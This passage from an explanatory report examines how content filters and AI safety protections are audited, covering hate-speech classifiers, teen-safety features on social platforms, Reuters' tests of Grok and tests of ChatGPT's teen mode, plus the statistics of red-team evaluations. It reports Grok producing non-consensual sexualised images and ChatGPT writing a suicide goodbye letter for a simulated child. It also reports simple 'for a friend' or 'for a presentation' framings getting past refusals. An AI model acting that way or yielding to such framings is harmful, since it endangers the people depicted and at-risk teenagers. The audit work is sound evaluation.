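Google's service would have ranked first if only misses were measured, but it also blocked more than half of the acceptable comments. The results were even worse when separated by target group. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. All five services missed more on SBIC than on Civil Comments.

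Comparing error rates between groups can mislead if the sentences about one group are harder to judge. The researchers therefore also replaced minority terms with their majority counterparts and compared the scores, using 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from a dataset of real posts. Most minority terms raised the hate score, and terms for LGBTQ people did so on every service. The word "gay" had a much larger effect than the label "LGBTQ". Google over-blocked sentences about Muslims at a high rate, but changing only the group name did not have a large effect. Other words in those sentences, such as "Islam", may have caused the over-blocking.

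The researchers used SHAP, which hides different combinations of words to calculate how much each word contributes to the score. This took more than a million queries. Group names such as "gay" and "hindu" were among the words that contributed most to false alarms, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences get through the filter.

The researchers then read about 2,000 of the apparent errors. They thought the label was wrong in 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses, depending on the service. They were unsure about many others. Label errors on this scale would change the rates, but they are too few to account for a miss rate of 50%.

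Providers can reply that nobody should use the scores this way. Jigsaw advises customers against fully automated moderation, and Google's documentation says customers should not depend on its scores "for reliability or accuracy". Customers are also responsible for choosing the threshold, which greatly affects how many hateful items the filter misses. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful sentences at the threshold the auditors used, but its AUC was 82.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen hateful sentence had an 82.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A customer could have caught more hateful sentences by lowering the threshold, but would also have had more false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues respond that most of the providers give customers little guidance on where to set the threshold.

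### The same sentences in seven systems

*Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes (2025) of the University of Pennsylvania, extended the idea of changing one feature to more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The researchers built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 combinations. The rest were positive or neutral sentences, included to measure false alarms. The researchers ran every sentence through Perspective, four general-purpose language models, and dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and the French company Mistral.

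The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 on Perspective to 0.943 on Mistral's moderation service. That difference alone doesn't prove that the systems would make different decisions, because a score of 0.6 may mean different things on different scales. Perspective doesn't give yes-or-no verdicts. From the verdicts of the other two services, Mistral's and OpenAI's, the researchers worked out that Mistral's flagged anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40.

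Comparing scores for different groups within one system avoids the problem of scale. OpenAI's moderation service gave hostile sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814 and the same sentences about "woke people" an average of 0.417. Whether this gap is a fault depends on the policy the filter is meant to enforce. Hate speech policies usually protect religion, and many don't protect political views.

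Positive sentences can also be hard to label. Mistral's moderation service scored a sentence praising members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes treat a high score as a false positive because the sentence is positive and contains no slur. But Twitch, for example, forbids users from supporting or promoting hate groups, so a high score would be correct under its rule.

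Mistral Large, one of the general-purpose models, often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its average leaves out many of the most extreme cases and is harder to compare with the other models' averages. The researchers' prompt for the general-purpose models also deliberately gave no definition of hate speech, so a platform that gave the same model its full policy might get different results.

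These results also don't show how any particular social network behaves. Fasching says in an article from Penn's Annenberg School for Communication that Facebook, Instagram and X don't disclose which models they use, though he thinks it "highly likely" that they use or are considering these or similar ones. The Twitch audit is stronger evidence about a platform because its messages passed through the platform's own filter.

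### When the filter has seen the test

Public datasets save testers a great deal of labelling, but providers can download them too. If a provider trains its filter on the test items, the filter may recognise them without being able to handle new ones, a problem researchers call contamination. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier audit of four of the services by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, found that Amazon's service scored 92.2% on comments that Jigsaw had released, far above its results elsewhere. The auditors suspected contamination but could not confirm it without access to Amazon's training data. Long, openly abusive comments may also be easier to classify, which could explain the high score.

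A familiar dataset can be misleading even without proof of contamination. Jigsaw reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on Jigsaw's own test data. The later audit of five services measured 0.97 for Perspective on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. A tester who used only Civil Comments would have confirmed Jigsaw's figure.

Contamination makes a filter look better than it is, so it can't explain AutoMod's high miss rates. It is a more serious problem when a filter scores well. The best protection is to write new items and keep them private until the test is over, but this makes the result harder for others to check. Fasching and Lelkes generated new sentences for their study and did not publish them, though their template method is easy to repeat.

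A test set can also overstate a filter's accuracy if it relies on text from older language models. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors performed worse on hate speech from newer models, which have larger vocabularies.

### Test sentences and real traffic

A filter can do well on a carefully written test and still do badly on real posts. Tonneau and colleagues measured the average precision of publicly available classifiers, including Perspective. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck (a set of short sentences that each test a specific ability), 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on 240,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022.

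Average precision fell partly because only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful. A classifier that assigned scores at random would get an average precision of about 50% on a test set that was half hateful, but only about 0.7% on these tweets, so 9.4% is well above chance. It is not the share of hate speech that the classifiers caught. Even so, the best classifier did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any language or country.

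Many of the false alarms were insults or profanity that attacked no protected group. Such posts made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier rated most hateful in each sample. These naturally occurring near-twins far outnumber real hate speech. The targets of the hateful tweets also differed from those that academic datasets emphasise. In the German sample, for instance, up to 66% of the hateful tweets targeted political groups.

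Random samples solve this problem but require a lot of labelling. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a tester has to label about 143,000 posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes how methods that find hateful posts with less labelling produce a collection that no longer represents the platform.

Over-blocking is much easier to measure, since almost any random sample of ordinary messages consists mainly of acceptable ones. Artificial test sets can also mislead most about over-blocking. If 1% of Twitch messages were hateful, AutoMod's overall error rates would imply a precision of about 1%. That estimate would be far too pessimistic if ordinary chat contained few sentences like those in DynaHate, which were written to fool classifiers. A tester can get a fairer picture by using planted items to measure misses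 and a random sample of real messages to measure over-blocking.

### When the dataset and the provider use different rules

Twitch could object that SBIC's annotators rated how offensive each post was, and that a post can be offensive without breaking Twitch's ban on hateful conduct. Some of AutoMod's apparent misses may therefore be messages that Twitch chooses to allow.

A comparison by Shukla and colleagues helps answer this objection. They had seven language models judge 10,000 messages from the same datasets against Twitch's community guidelines. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the messages labelled hateful, while AutoMod caught 24%. If the labels were badly out of line with Twitch's rule, models applying that rule should have disagreed with them more often. The models may have been trained on these public datasets, which would bring their answers closer to the labels. They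 may also be too slow or costly for live chat, where a filter has to decide almost instantly. That could justify Twitch's use of a weaker filter, but it wouldn't change AutoMod's miss rate.

Better models don't remove the need to specify the rule. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that language models often disagree markedly about the same content, and proposes a checklist instead of a single judgement of whether something is hateful. Testers could label their items this way, recording separately whether a post names a protected group, attacks it or only quotes an attack. They could then calculate error rates under both the provider's rule and a stricter one without relabelling anything, and see how many of the filter's errors count as errors under both.

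## Checking advertised protections with test accounts

Some filters protect only certain users. If a platform promises to hide violent videos from 13-year-olds, a researcher with an adult account can't tell whether it does. The researcher needs a test account, made to imitate a particular kind of user. Many published tests with such accounts concern children, for whom companies have announced dozens of protections.

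### Turning announcements into tests

A tester can start with the protections a company advertises. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, Fairplay's September 2025 report on Instagram, reviewed the 53 entries in Meta's public list of youth safety announcements. It looked for features that Meta presented as safety measures, that users could reach in the app, and whose effects a tester could observe. It excluded four entries that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons, leaving 47.

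For each entry they wrote a scenario that specified the kind of account, the conditions that should activate the protection and what should then happen. For example, Meta says that its Hidden Words feature filters offensive words out of teenagers' comments and message requests. To test this, someone has to choose an insult, a place to post it, and two accounts to send and receive it. The feature fails if the recipient sees the insult.

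The team created accounts for teenagers, for supervising parents, and for adults and teenagers who might harass others. The teen accounts kept Instagram's default settings, as they would on a new phone from a parent. The team tested the teen accounts immediately and again after two weeks. It tested each feature by using it normally, by trying to get round it as a teenager might, and by trying to reach the teenager as an outsider might.

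Testers also have to check that their accounts have the protection. OpenAI introduced its August 2026 protections for teenagers gradually, so the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) confirmed that its test accounts had the new mode before testing it. Some protections, such as alerts to parents, act where the teenager can't see them. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) developed risky conversations through the API, then had trained people replay them in the ordinary ChatGPT interface from a child's account while the team watched the linked parent's inbox for alerts.

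Ideally, a second team repeats the tests. Arturo Béjar, a Meta whistleblower, ran the first Instagram tests in March 2025, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy repeated them with him in June and July. In March, adult accounts could message teenagers who didn't follow them, although Meta had announced four years earlier that this was no longer possible. Meta had fixed this by the second round. The researchers kept screen recordings from both rounds, so readers can tell whether a fault was fixed or the original finding was wrong.

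A pass-or-fail test works best for a fixed rule, such as "strangers cannot message this account". One delivered message from a stranger shows that the rule isn't reliably enforced, and a few blocked ones are fair evidence that it is, since the software should treat every stranger alike. A filter that judges content will get some items right and others wrong, so a few trials provide little information about its miss rate.

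### Instagram's teen protections

The Instagram team rated each feature red, yellow or green. Red meant the feature was no longer available or a tester could get round it in under three minutes. Yellow meant it worked but had a serious limitation, such as being off by default or reducing harm instead of preventing it. Green meant it worked as described. The second-to-last row of this table is calculated by subtracting the two published categories from the totals.

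| Category | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate contact and conduct | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent, and age verification | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| All features | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) | 8 (17%) |

The 64% is a share of announcements, not the share of harmful material that Instagram's filters miss. Some entries on Meta's list describe changes to an existing tool. The team could not trigger nine of the listed features and concluded that Meta appeared to have discontinued them. A list that still advertises discontinued features deserves criticism, but those features don't show that a working filter makes errors.

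The sensitive content category comes closest to testing filters, and none of the protections in it passed. Test accounts registered to teenagers received recommendations for sexual descriptions, videos of people falling to their deaths and posts promoting self-harm, although Meta says it puts teenagers on its most restrictive content setting. The category also covers the "not interested" button, which isn't a filter and made little difference to what Instagram recommended. The tests show that the setting lets harmful posts through, but the team did not measure how often.

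The contact category mixes filters with rules about who may message whom. Hidden Words is clearly a filter. The testers sent a message from one teen account to another that called the recipient a whore and told her to kill herself, and it arrived without a warning. They also posted an abusive comment, which Instagram neither hid nor flagged. Meta's description of Hidden Words includes comments, though Meta could object that the message wasn't covered, because the filter applies to message requests and a message between connected accounts isn't a request.

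According to *Meta's safety features fail teens, child safety groups find*, Meta's anti-bullying filters failed to activate when researchers used the same harassing phrases that Meta had included in a press release promoting the filters. Because Meta chose those phrases itself, it can hardly argue that the testers applied the wrong rule to them. The same article names two features that worked, neither of which has to judge what a message means: a "quiet mode" that silences notifications at night, and a requirement that parents approve changes to a child's settings.

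The scoring was harsh on filters in one respect. Every realistic filter misses something, so a tester could reasonably say that even a good one only "reduces" harm and rate it yellow. This harshness would not explain the eight red ratings for sensitive content.

Meta called the findings erroneous and misleading, according to tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*. The report also had a political purpose. It urges the US Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, and its foreword is by two bereaved parents who lead campaign groups. Cybersecurity for Democracy said it did not help write the section on legislation and does not endorse bills. Readers have more reason to trust the recorded results than the report's estimate that hundreds of thousands of risky contacts may have taken place while adults could message teenagers, because the tests did not measure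 how many such contacts occurred.

### Eighty-six features on four platforms

A larger audit, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, covered Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* says researchers at the Cybersafety Research Center, run by New York University and Northeastern University, tested the platforms from December 2025 to June 2026. The non-profit Heat Initiative supported the work and helped publish it.

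The researchers asked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. A feature had to meet both conditions to pass. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives these results:

| Platform | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 29 | 20 |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 |
| YouTube | 22 | 10 |
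| Snapchat | 11 | 8 |
| Total stated by the university | 86 | 51 |

The failures in the rows add up to 50, not 51. YouTube's 10 out of 22 also conflicts with Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*, which says that every platform failed at least half of its tests. A figure of 11 for YouTube would resolve both discrepancies, so the 10 is probably a mistake.

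Nine of the 51 features were "missing", meaning that the researchers could not trigger them even by following the company's instructions. Another 34 were "broken", because they either failed or were trivially easy to evade, and 12 of those were also hard to find. The last eight worked but were "buried" in settings that the average child would not reach. So 43 of the 86 features, exactly half, did not function properly. The eight buried features are still a problem because they don't protect children unless someone turns them on.

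The total of 51 also includes reminders to take breaks and limits on screen time, only a third of which succeeded. The failures most relevant to filters were in bullying and search. Every safeguard for regulating how users treat one another failed on all four platforms. Instagram advertises a prompt to reconsider an abusive comment, but it did not appear when one teen account bullied another in explicit language. Many features relied on lists of forbidden words, which a misspelling could bypass.

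TikTok is supposed to block minors from searching for material about eating disorders and self-harm. After a teen account searched for eating disorder content, TikTok suggested further searches, including "how to pretend to eat your food". The search filter may have checked what the user typed while another component produced suggestions without the same check. A tester who checked only whether TikTok blocked the original search would have missed the suggestions.

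The features that passed included Instagram's default of making teenagers' accounts private and TikTok's service for children under 13, who can watch videos but cannot comment or send messages. Laura Edelson, who led the study, concluded that safe defaults work well, and that for the youngest users, removing a risky function instead of building a guardrail around it also works. Her examples are fixed rules, like the two that worked on Instagram in 2025, and such rules are easier to build and verify than a filter that has to recognise cruelty.

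Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reported that the companies largely disputed the audit. TikTok said an internal review had confirmed that its features were working as intended. That is another self-report, and it would carry more weight if TikTok had published the tests behind it. YouTube cited a survey in which 84% of parents who had used its supervision tools said the tools gave them confidence. Those parents may feel confident, but most have probably never posed as a child and tried to defeat the tools.

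Instagram had 20 failures out of 29 (69%) in the 2026 audit and 30 reds out of 47 (64%) in the 2025 audit. The higher percentage is not evidence of a decline, because the two audits divided the features differently and used different scoring rules. For example, a feature that worked but was hard to find could get yellow in 2025 and fail in 2026.

### Grok after X's promise

On 14 January 2026, after complaints about Grok's edited images, X made a narrower promise. It announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Because the promise covered a specific behaviour on a specific channel, anyone with an account and a photograph could test it.

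Between 14 and 16 January, Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot 55 prompts asking for sexualised or humiliating versions of clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They often told Grok that the person pictured had not consented, but all of the subjects had agreed to take part, so the test created no new victims. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 cases, or 82%. Some of those prompts may have reached Grok before X had finished introducing its changes. Reuters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. The difference between the rounds may be due to chance, but an unfinished rollout is unlikely to explain 29 failures two weeks after the announcement.

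X's statement was about Grok's public account, but Reuters tested the chatbot that people use in private. Reuters also reported that the public account was producing fewer such images than before. X may therefore have kept much of its literal promise while still letting people make the same images with the same model elsewhere. Testing only the public account would have made the fix look more complete than it was.

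The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. Their refusals rule out the excuses that the requests were too ambiguous to recognise or that no available system could block them. The comparison doesn't show that the rivals have better filters overall. Testing that would also require harmless requests, such as changing the colour of a coat, to check for over-blocking.

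xAI replied to Reuters with its stock phrase "Legacy Media Lies". It did not identify any error in the counts.

Within days, on 27 January, Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that rates media and technology for families, judged Grok unsafe for teenagers after a broader test. It cited poor identification of users under 18, weak guardrails and frequent sexual and violent material. That verdict covers text, voice and AI companions as well as images, so it's less direct evidence about X's promise than the Reuters prompts. Regulators had also opened investigations by then. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images of children that Grok had created, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). An investigation or a lawsuit shows that officials took the complaints seriously, but it doesn't establish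 whether the January repair worked.

### ChatGPT's crisis advice for teenagers

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that it turns on for users it knows or suspects are aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August. It repeated those prompts between 25 August and 28 September, bringing the total to more than 4,000.

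Many protections held up. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play and generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. These refusals may have come from the model's training rather than a filter.

The institute also found problems with how ChatGPT referred teenagers to sources of help. Before the tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists read 390 mental health prompts and decided that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what each response to those 201 prompts contained.

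| Response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to speak to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is based on the 74% figure and depends on not counting a trusted adult as a resource. If advice to tell a parent had counted, the miss rate after the launch would have been at most 6%. The psychiatrists may be right that a teenager in danger needs a professional or a hotline, especially if the trusted adults are part of the problem. But OpenAI could choose a different standard, and that would not mean its safeguard had malfunctioned.

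That objection doesn't account for all the results. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression. A drop as large as the second is harder to defend as a deliberate choice. However, the model may also have changed between the two periods, so the new teen mode isn't necessarily the cause.

The institute also looked for unnecessary referrals. The psychiatrists had decided that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one for 27 of them. Offering resources this readily would improve a chatbot's score on a test that measured only missed referrals. The institute warned that teenagers who see a hotline after ordinary questions may stop reading the advice before they need it.

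According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true, because the number of hotlines displayed would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT, if more of them discussed a crisis, or if ChatGPT gave more referrals to people who didn't need them. To answer the institute's finding, OpenAI would have to publish how often ChatGPT displayed a hotline in conversations that warranted one, and say who decided which conversations did.

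### The missing parental alerts

OpenAI also promises to notify a linked parent in "limited high-risk situations". The component that flags conversations for these alerts is a content filter too, although it doesn't block anything.

To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers: one considering suicide, one cutting herself, one severely restricting food and one purging. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Testers made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, but no parent received an alert.

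OpenAI objected that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It told the Associated Press that "the bulk of" the testing may have finished before the controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

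The objection is strong for the accounts linked for less than three hours. The lack of alerts from those accounts shows that a newly linked family has no working alerts for several hours, which parents would want to know, but it does not show whether the filter recognises a crisis. The accounts linked for longer are much better evidence, but the institute did not say how many there were. A table of each account's linking and conversation times would settle most of this dispute. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after the tests, so the institute could not have learned of it there.

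Two older accounts did produce alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old, and the psychiatrists judged that 541 of them warranted crisis resources. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, of which 251 warranted a resource. The parent again received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on its topic. Linking delays can't explain why there were so few alerts over weeks of testing. But 2 out of 251 isn't a detection rate, because a sensible system might send one alert per conversation instead of one for every worrying sentence.

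The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a long history of worrying conversations and not on how severe any one of them is. That would explain the pattern, but so would other differences between the accounts. The older accounts had been linked for longer, and at least the one that produced alerts after the launch was on a paid plan, whereas the new accounts were free. A better experiment would be to link several accounts, use them for two weeks of homework questions and then introduce a single explicit crisis. If no alert followed, the reason could not be a delay in linking or that the accounts were too new.

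Some evidence suggests that the alerts have become faster. When Common Sense Media first assessed OpenAI's parental controls in October 2025, alerts often took more than 24 hours to arrive. By comparison, the institute says that AI mental health apps designed for teenagers called a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of similar disclosures. Those apps serve fewer people and are built for this purpose, so the comparison shows what is possible more than what we should expect from a general chatbot.

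OpenAI also disputed the test of age prediction, which is meant to move teenagers who registered as adults into the protected mode. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and repeatedly said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never enabled the teen mode. OpenAI says that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users have some extra protection in the meantime. Seven days is therefore too short to show that the system fails by OpenAI's own standard, but the test does show that a child could use the adult version for at least a week. It also shows that a chatbot's acknowledgment of a user's age is no evidence that the matching safeguards are on.

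In another dispute, the two sides agreed on what had happened. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, and testers found that a teenager could leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from a message. OpenAI said this was intentional. The feature isn't a content filter, but the disagreement shows why testers should quote the exact promise before they run a test. OpenAI's help page describes only how new chats begin, but a parent might take the name "Study Hours" to mean that a teenager can't leave the tutoring mode.

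### Who decided that a response was harmful

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *Safety Not Found*, another test of ChatGPT with simulated children. Newsroom America, which gets the group's name slightly wrong, reports that 41% of responses were harmful and that simple bypass techniques doubled this to 82%. ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm and drugs to induce vomiting, and it wrote a goodbye letter for a supposed 13-year-old. It also failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis.

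The goodbye letter would count as a failure under almost any rule. The 41% is harder to interpret because the article doesn't give the number of responses, the wording of the prompts or the rule for calling a response harmful. It also omits how long the parent accounts had been linked, which matters given OpenAI's objection to the earlier test, and it includes no reply from OpenAI.

CCDH had run a similar test a year earlier. Commbox's *Fake friend*, a summary of that report, says that 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful. The fall to 41% is weak evidence of progress because CCDH obtained the earlier figure by sending prompts through the API, which has no parental alerts or teen accounts. The 53% therefore reflects the model's behavior more than the safeguards for ChatGPT's younger users. In a separate part of the 2025 test, researchers held conversations through accounts for three 13-year-old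 characters and often got past refusals by saying that the information was "for a friend" or "for a presentation".

Those excuses also make the responses harder to label. A pupil preparing a presentation on eating disorders can reasonably ask how people hide them, and a general answer may be suitable for a classroom, but the same answer could help a child who is already ill hide the illness. One labeller might judge only the response, while another might also consider what the character disclosed earlier, so they could reach very different percentages from the same transcripts.

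The tests differed in who made this decision. Reuters took most of the rule for its prompts from X's announcement, and few people would dispute that a non-consensual bikini picture breaks it. The Instagram researchers compared features with Meta's descriptions but rated them on a colour scheme of their own. The Youth AI Safety Institute had psychiatrists classify its prompts before anyone saw a response, so testers couldn't adjust the standard to suit the results. It also had at least three experts review the quality of the responses to each prompt, but it didn't calculate how often its raters agreed, so readers can't judge how much the scores depend on who assigned them.

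A group's funding and goals could also influence these choices. CCDH campaigns against the companies it tests, and it says its research is helping Oregon's case against OpenAI. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, according to ABC News. That funding might encourage leniency, though the group still gave ChatGPT its worst rating. The institute also let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors, which revealed the three-hour linking delay before publication.

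The two autumn tests also appear to contradict each other. The institute found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm, while CCDH reported that ChatGPT recommended such methods to simulated children. The safeguards may have changed between September and November, or CCDH may have used more persistent prompts or a wider definition of harm. An independent reader could distinguish these explanations by labelling both sets of transcripts under one rule, without knowing which group had produced them.

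## How many tests are needed and what the numbers prove

Showing that a filter rarely fails takes hundreds or thousands of test items, because a filter with a low miss rate will often make no errors on a short test.

### A test with no misses

A filter that misses 2% of harmful items will still block every item in more than a third of 50-item tests. If the true miss rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of blocking *n* items in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When a filter blocks all *n* items, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

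Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

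| Items sent, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Chance that a filter missing 1 in 1,000 gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

If a filter blocks all 299 items in a test, the result supports the claim that its miss rate is under 1%. Blocking all 2,995 items in a larger test supports the claim that the rate is under 0.1%. In the first case, a filter with a miss rate of 1% or more would have had less than a 5% chance of blocking every item. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the miss rate is under 1%.

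The tester has to fix the number of items in advance and report every run. If a filter misses 1% of items and its provider runs the 299-item test 20 times, there is a 64% chance that at least one run will have no misses, and the provider could publish only that one. To allow one miss and still support a miss rate under 1%, a tester needs 473 items.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. The largest of the eight public test sets in the paper has 2,100 items, too few to support a claim of "under 0.1%" even with a perfect score. The paper also calculates how far a test with no failures should shift belief between two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts without a failure multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by ten. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same shift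 takes 4,602 prompts. A result of one failure in 520 prompts still favours 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

The highest miss rate a tester can accept depends on how much harmful material people send. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. If users send a million requests a day that a filter should block, a miss rate of 0.1% lets 1,000 through each day. Supporting a limit of 0.001% would take almost 300,000 tests without a miss. For harms that rare, Kaur argues that the field should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

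### Near-duplicates, repeats and the wrong population

The formula assumes that each item is an independent draw, but testers often write one harmful sentence and then vary it. A filter that detects one version will probably detect most of the others, so the later versions add little information.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of items in a family of variations and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different families) to 1 (always the same). Suppose a tester sends 300 items in 30 families of ten. If *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 items provide as much information as about 158 independent ones, and a clean result supports a limit of about 1.9% instead of 1%. If *ρ* is 1, the 300 items provide only as much information as 30 independent ones,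 and the limit rises to 9.5%.

These adjusted limits are approximations. For the final calculation, Kaur recommends a model that lets the failure rate vary between families. A test with no misses also provides no data for estimating *ρ*, so the tester has to take *ρ* from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for families automatically. They converted prompts to embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and grouped the prompts that were close to each other. In their tests on four sets of attack prompts, treating every prompt as independent could overstate the number of independent samples by 1.3 to 5.6 times.

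Similar meaning may not be the right basis for grouping test messages when testing a content filter. Twitch's AutoMod missed nearly all hateful messages that contained no slurs, whichever group they attacked. A hundred such messages, each attacking a different group, would differ in meaning, but AutoMod's results on them would be almost as alike as its results on a hundred copies of one message.

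A chatbot's replies vary at random, so sending the same item several times gives a more reliable verdict on that item. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt under 20 different random settings on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A single attempt agreed with the majority verdict for that prompt 92.5% of the time, and three attempts agreed 95% of the time. However, 299 attempts at one question provide no evidence about other questions.

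Testers therefore have to say what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, which reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If a tester keeps rewording a request until the filter fails, basing each message on the last reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial, even if it takes a hundred messages.

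Even when test items are independent, the limit they support applies only to the population from which the tester drew them. If a tester samples English requests and the filter blocks all 2,995, the tester still doesn't know how it handles requests in Hindi, and sending more English ones won't help. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical wording or meaning, the prompts averaged 0.18 to 0.19 in similarity to one another but less than 0.06 to the real queries. Some difference is expected because most people don't make harmful requests. The harmful prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

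### Whether Grok improved between two rounds of tests

When a filter misses some test items and blocks others, the tester needs both a lower and an upper bound on its miss rate. The exact 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) excludes rates so low that they would produce at least the observed number of misses less than 2.5% of the time. It also excludes rates so high that they would produce that number or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

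A common shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is the observed rate *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of tests. If the filter misses nothing, the margin is zero even after a single test, which wrongly implies that the filter is perfect. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies such shortcuts only for large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points.

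Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports two rounds of tests from January. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 69.1% to 90.9%. In the second, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), with an interval of 51.5% to 80.9%.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, so the difference needs its own calculation. The observed fall was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 31. If nothing about Grok had changed, two rounds of these sizes would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. The data therefore neither establish an improvement at the 95% level nor rule one out. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Reuters could not tell whether the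 lower rate came from changes to the model or policy, or from randomness.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the prompts weren't independent. In one case a reporter asked for a picture of a colleague in a bikini, got it, and then asked for a more humiliating pose. After complying with the first request, Grok may have been more likely to comply with the next.

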